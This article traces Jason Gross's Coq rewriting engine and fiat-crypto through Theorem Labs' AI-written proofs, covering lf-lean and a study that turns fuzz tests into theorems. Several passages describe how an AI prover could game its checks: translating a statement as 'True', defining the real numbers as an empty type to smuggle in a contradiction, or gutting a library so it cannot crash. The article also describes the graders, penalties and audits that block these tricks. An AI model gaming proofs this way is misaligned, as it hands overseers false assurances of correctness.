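In a test with additions of zero under nested names, Coq's built-in tactics hit their time limits at a few hundred names, while the engine took about 10 seconds for 5,000. In a test without names, the engine was slower on small expressions, and Coq's plain `rewrite` also beat it on large ones with few zeros to remove. The setup of this second test favoured the engine, because Gross and colleagues started from a short function that generates the expression. Converting the full expression to a syntax tree took as long as Coq's entire `rewrite`, and they left that step out because faster conversion methods exist, such as the 2018 shortcut.

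Code converted by hand to continuation-passing style was still faster than the engine. On the largest expressions in one test, it took 0.1 seconds, while the engine took 6. That slowdown seems acceptable because the engine makes the manual conversion unnecessary.

On fiat-crypto, the engine was 10 to 1,000 times as fast as the 2019 version and generated essentially the same code. The old version spent most of its time building a syntax tree, because it did so after partial evaluation, when the expression was already long. The new version builds the tree from the short template, before partial evaluation. The team could also translate the rewriter into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and run it as a separate program, which was about ten times as fast as running it inside Coq. The "about 1000×" in the paper's abstract is the speedup for this separate program, at the top of the range.

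P-384 now worked, and the 32-bit code for P-521, a larger curve that needs 18 limbs, took under four minutes to generate. Building fiat-crypto's three rewriters takes about five minutes in total, but the team only has to rebuild them when the rules change.

The engine also made fiat-crypto easier to extend. The team dropped the continuation-passing versions of its algorithms, and could often add an optimisation just by proving a new rule. Users asked for support for two more kinds of hardware, and the team added it this way. Developers in industry could run the OCaml program without installing Coq or asking for help.

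### Costs and limits

Running the engine inside Coq adds nothing to the trusted base, but it relies on fast evaluators that were already in the kernel. Nobody had proved those evaluators correct, and Gross complains of "complexity creep" in the kernel. Anyone who uses the separate program also has to trust the translation to OCaml and the OCaml compiler.

The engine handles only part of Coq's language. It doesn't support most dependent types, which are types that depend on values. It can replace a term only with an equal term, while Coq's own tactics also work with other relations. Any condition on a rule has to be a yes-or-no check on known constants.

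Rewriting and the range calculation also run as separate passes, which can be slow. When the team moved some simplification rules after the range calculation, the time to generate Montgomery code grew with the fourth power of the prime's length instead of the square. The common curves are small enough that this matters little. But for the 3,072-bit prime 2³⁰⁷² − 1103717, Gross and colleagues estimate that generation would take between a week and a month. The final code would have about 42,000 lines, and the intermediate code nearly 11.5 million.

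They expect any proof assistant designed like Coq to have the same bottlenecks, but they have little evidence from other systems. Lean 3.4.2 finished the one-limb case in a little under a minute but had not finished the two-limb case after four hours. Lean 4 has since replaced that version, so the result may no longer hold. In Isabelle, Aehlig and his co-authors found their engine 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard rewriting tactic, which suggests that recording every step is slow there too. Isabelle's simpler logic, though, allows a kernel design that avoids one source of quadratic growth. Some of Coq's problems were ordinary bugs, and its developers have fixed several of them since Gross took his measurements.

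### Towards a faster proof engine

The extended paper presents the rewriter as a first piece of a larger project to improve the proof engine, the part of a proof assistant that builds proofs out of basic operations. Gross and colleagues propose to measure how the running time of each operation grows, and to redesign the operations whose running time grows too fast. Rewriting was a natural place to start because the `rewrite` tactic appears over 350,000 times in the 70 or so projects that Coq's developers use for testing, second only to `apply`.

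Gross and Rajashree Agrawal wrote most of the new text, which is about what it would take for verification to keep up with the largest computations people run. Their most extreme example is a large language model, for which they estimate 10¹² to 10¹³ lines of proof by "wildly extrapolating" from the usual ratio of proof to code. The largest projects at the time had a little over a million. With trillions of lines, even a small inefficiency in how proof time grows would make the project infeasible.

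Jon Rosario, another of Chlipala's students at MIT, worked toward the same goal. His *Prototyping a Scalable Proof Engine* (2025) presents a design and an implementation whose running time grows linearly with several important variables. He describes this as groundwork, and still calls the verification of large programs in Rocq or Lean "painfully slow". To his knowledge, no widely available proof engine offers strong performance guarantees.

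## What Theorem took from this work, and how its bet has fared

Gross thinks verification stayed rare because experts had to write the proofs, which made it uneconomical for nearly everyone. He estimates that fiat-crypto alone took fifteen person-years. AI can now write the proofs, but it also makes them more necessary because it produces code faster than people can review it. In its lf-lean post, Theorem Labs predicts that companies will either wait for human reviewers or ship unreviewed code.

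Other researchers had reached similar conclusions. Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

### From slow proofs to a company

Gross connects his doctorate with this problem by remarking that proof assistants are "systematically slow". The steps in between have to be inferred from his papers and co-authors. He and Rajashree Agrawal had worked together on the extended 2023 paper about the rewriting engine, and that paper raised the prospect of proofs about whole language models.

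The next year they and six colleagues published *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on how to shorten proofs about neural networks. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and each extra number in the list multiplies this by 64.

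Someone who understands how the network finds its answer can write a much shorter proof, though the shorter proof usually guarantees a lower accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and their colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. The main obstacle was that each simplification leaves a small unexplained error, and these errors add up. As in Gross's thesis, the problem was how fast the computation needed for a proof grows, but this time the team tried to reduce it by using the structure of the network rather than by improving the proof assistant.

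Gross and Agrawal founded Theorem in 2025. In January 2026, Huge Magazine (2026) described it as a four-person team in San Francisco that had gone through the startup programme Y Combinator.

### Splitting a property into smaller tests

Theorem's first published technique, from October 2025, produces tests rather than proofs. Theorem's example was a bug that Anthropic had disclosed the month before. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a step called top-K keeps only the K most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate version of this step, which sometimes dropped the most likely token.

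A property-based test for this could generate many inputs and check that the most likely token is always among those kept. But if a bug affects one input in a billion, it takes about a billion random tests to hit it. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* presents a technique called fractional proof decomposition, for which the amount of testing grows only with the logarithm of the bug's rarity. If so, catching a bug that is a thousand times rarer takes a fixed amount of extra testing, not a thousand times as much.

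The technique splits the property into smaller ones, much as a mathematician splits a theorem into lemmas, and tests each one separately. Suppose the second stage of a program fails on one of its thousand possible inputs, but the first stage passes it that input only once in a billion runs. Finding the bug would take about a billion runs of the whole program, but only about a thousand if the second stage is tested directly.

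Gross himself likens this splitting to partial evaluation, which fiat-crypto uses to specialise its templates. The example is weaker as evidence that the technique finds unknown bugs, because Theorem built the tests after Anthropic had disclosed the bug and already knew which property to state and which step to take apart.

### One specification generator for 1,276 translations

Theorem moved on to full proofs in February 2026 with lf-lean, a project led by Gross. Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and reasoning about programs, from Rocq to Lean, and to prove that each translation matched the original.

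Normally somebody would have to specify what a correct translation is for each statement. Gross instead developed a generator, part of a system called rocq-dove, that derives the specification from the Rocq source. People only have to review the generator once. For each statement, the process is:

1. The generator produces the theorem that a correct translation has to satisfy.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean translation.
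3. An existing tool converts the Lean code back into Rocq, so that one theorem can talk about both versions.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the two versions are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem and makes no unsupported assumptions. If it doesn't, the agent tries again.

Defining "equivalent" was tricky. Rocq treats identical datatype definitions in different files as different types, so equality is too strict a standard. The usual alternative is isomorphism, which means each type can be converted into the other and back without losing anything. But by that standard any two true statements are equivalent, so an agent could translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "True". The generator therefore requires the parts to match as well. If a type is F applied to A and B, its translation must be a translation of F applied to translations of A and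 B.

The grader also has to stop agents from introducing a contradiction that would let them prove anything. Some Rocq files assume that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, without defining them. An agent could contradict those properties by defining the real numbers in Lean as an empty type.

This resembles fiat-crypto's use of one general algorithm for many primes. Theorem Labs doesn't mention fiat-crypto in the post, so the parallel is an inference. The parallel is also only partial. Fiat-crypto's general proof covers every suitable prime, while in lf-lean only the specification comes from a general source and the AI has to find a new proof each time.

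Agents translated and proved 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without human help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and blocked the remaining 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest.

The agents needed the work split into small pieces. Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and no model succeeded when it tried to handle more than nine dependencies at once, so Theorem gave the agents the dependencies already translated and proved. Longer statements were also harder, measured by the computing they needed. Of the shortest statements, 93% were easy, but none that added 20 or more lines were, and many functions in ordinary software are longer than that.

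### The 350-fold speed-up

Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people about 2.75 person-years, including 2.5 for the proofs, and concludes that AI made it about 350 times as fast. But the 15 hours cover only the six hard statements. They appear to leave out the time that several of the post's eleven authors spent building the generator, the grader and the software that runs the agents. If that took even 1,000 hours, the speed-up on this project was only about fivefold, though later projects can reuse the tools.

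The post says that 215,000 lines of proof would take 2.5 person-years at the historical median of 2,558 verified lines per person-year, but at that rate they would take 84. The median counts only program lines, so it should be applied to the roughly 6,000 lines of Rocq source, which gives about 2.3 person-years. That is close to Theorem's figure, but it assumes that a textbook translation takes as long per line as an operating-system kernel or a compiler, whose developers also had to design the software. The 350 is therefore a rough estimate that compares a whole human project with the last 15 hours of this one.

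Theorem also infers from lf-lean that verified software is catching up with unverified software in the length of the tasks AI can complete. The evidence is too limited to establish a trend, because the trend line for verified software rests on four benchmarks, one of them lf-lean itself, and on human completion times that Theorem partly estimated.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Theorem and Anthropic published a much larger study, this time on widely used software. Gross and Agrawal were among its authors. For the study, Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, and Anthropic reports that Claude also found bugs "that had eluded detection for years".

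The team again avoided writing specifications by hand. Many open-source projects already have fuzz tests, which feed random bytes to a library and report any crash, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs them continuously. The team turned each of 239 such tests into a theorem that the test would pass on every input below 64 MB, not only on the inputs a fuzzer tries.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a critique from the National University of Singapore, describes how this works. The team compiles the library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes, so a proof that the program never crashes also rules those out. Software then combines the program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process to produce the theorem.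 The theorem is that the program always ends normally, whatever the modelled operating system does and wherever the data sits in memory.

Claude tries to prove this in Rocq, and the kernel checks the result. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the changed program, and Claude proves that instead. Claude could cheat by rewriting the library so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. The team discouraged this by penalising changes and giving Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects. They also logged and audited every change.

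A proof about the compiled program doesn't rely on the compiler that produced the program. CryptOpt and the verified server had the same advantage, though it isn't documented that the idea in the October study came from fiat-crypto.

### What the study found

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical program had 18,000 processor instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 team wrote about 8,000 lines per person-year, and at that pace 180 million lines would take over 20,000 person-years. A human team would probably have found shorter proofs, but none would have attempted this. This is the best evidence Theorem has that AI can do the work that made verification uneconomical.

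Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to produce. These results are useful even to someone who doubts the proofs, because a developer can reproduce a crash without trusting any of the models.

The researchers also proved more than the absence of crashes. Some fuzz tests compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, so a proof that such a test never fails also shows that decompression restores the original data. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal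 description of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran over 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. They needed these tests because a proof can't show that the formal description matches the Python people use.

The cost is less clear. Lim and colleagues list the token cost of generating proofs (the cost of the text the model reads and writes) among the things that still have to come down. They also want proofs to be reusable when libraries share code, which suggests Claude now proves some of the same code repeatedly.

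None of these sources gives the time Rocq took to check the proofs, so it isn't known whether checking time was a constraint again. It easily could have been, since a typical proof here is three times as long as seL4's, and Gross's thesis was about how badly Coq's running time could grow with size. Theorem may also have known how to avoid the slow cases from Gross's experience, but no source credits the rewriting engine or any other specific fix from the thesis.

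Other teams are getting proofs of similar size from AI. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel, also for RISC-V and in Rocq. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 8,725 instructions, or over 180 lines per instruction. This result is harder to prove because it covers processors that share memory.

### The limits of the models

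The proofs assume that Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux are right. They cover single-threaded programs that don't load libraries while running, and they don't cover hardware faults. Much real software uses several threads and loads libraries as it runs. The 64 MB limit matters less, since the team can raise it by generating a new theorem and repeating the proof.

Most PCs and servers have x86 processors, which can't run a RISC-V program. Their users run a different program compiled from the same source, normally without the added memory checks. The proof is still good evidence about the source code, but the compiler is back in the trusted base. This limit may be temporary. A week after the study came out, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running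 as a Linux process. He says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

The trusted base also includes Rocq's kernel and the OCaml compiler that builds it. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a proof checker. But Gross has complained about "complexity creep" in the kernel, which is a reason for a little more caution, especially when an AI system is rewarded for every proof that the kernel accepts.

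### The difficulty of choosing what to prove

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (September 2026) wrote that AI had moved the bottleneck to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such expertise. In their example, Claude translated code into Lean and found bugs that led to 16 fixes. They welcomed the fixes but pointed out that a proof about such a translation doesn't show that the translation is accurate. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology and counts Theorem's work among its early economic successes, but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified".

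The October study avoids part of this problem, because its theorems are about the compiled program itself. Lim and colleagues object to the other part, the use of fuzz tests as specifications. They give the example of a small library that opens a piece of data, reads from it and closes it. Its fuzz test does this:

```
h = open(input)
read(h, 64 bytes)
close(h)
```

The library has a bug. When a program asks for too many bytes, `read` cuts the request down to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof doesn't cover this case because the fuzz test reads only once. On the first read the total and the amount left are the same, so the test never crashes and the theorem is true.

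Fuzzing with the same test would miss the bug too, so the proof is an improvement on current practice. But people may wrongly take "verified" to mean that the whole library is safe. Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz test with one that can turn its input into any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They used AI agents to write such tests for 29 libraries, working out the rules for legal use from the code and documentation.

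Theorem had responded to the general objection in lf-lean, months before this critique. It argued that for translation, optimisation and restructuring, people can define correctness once for the whole type of task, because the new program only has to behave like the old one. It added that many new features are largely changes of this kind. That is a good answer where a trusted older version exists, but it doesn't help with new behaviour, or with a library whose existing behaviour is in doubt, as in the example of the two reads.

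The tests from Lim and colleagues would fit into Theorem's existing process without changes, but the proofs would be harder because they have to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls. The group has published the tests as a challenge for AI provers. It also checked every test by hand, and Theorem is trying to make that kind of review for each library unnecessary.
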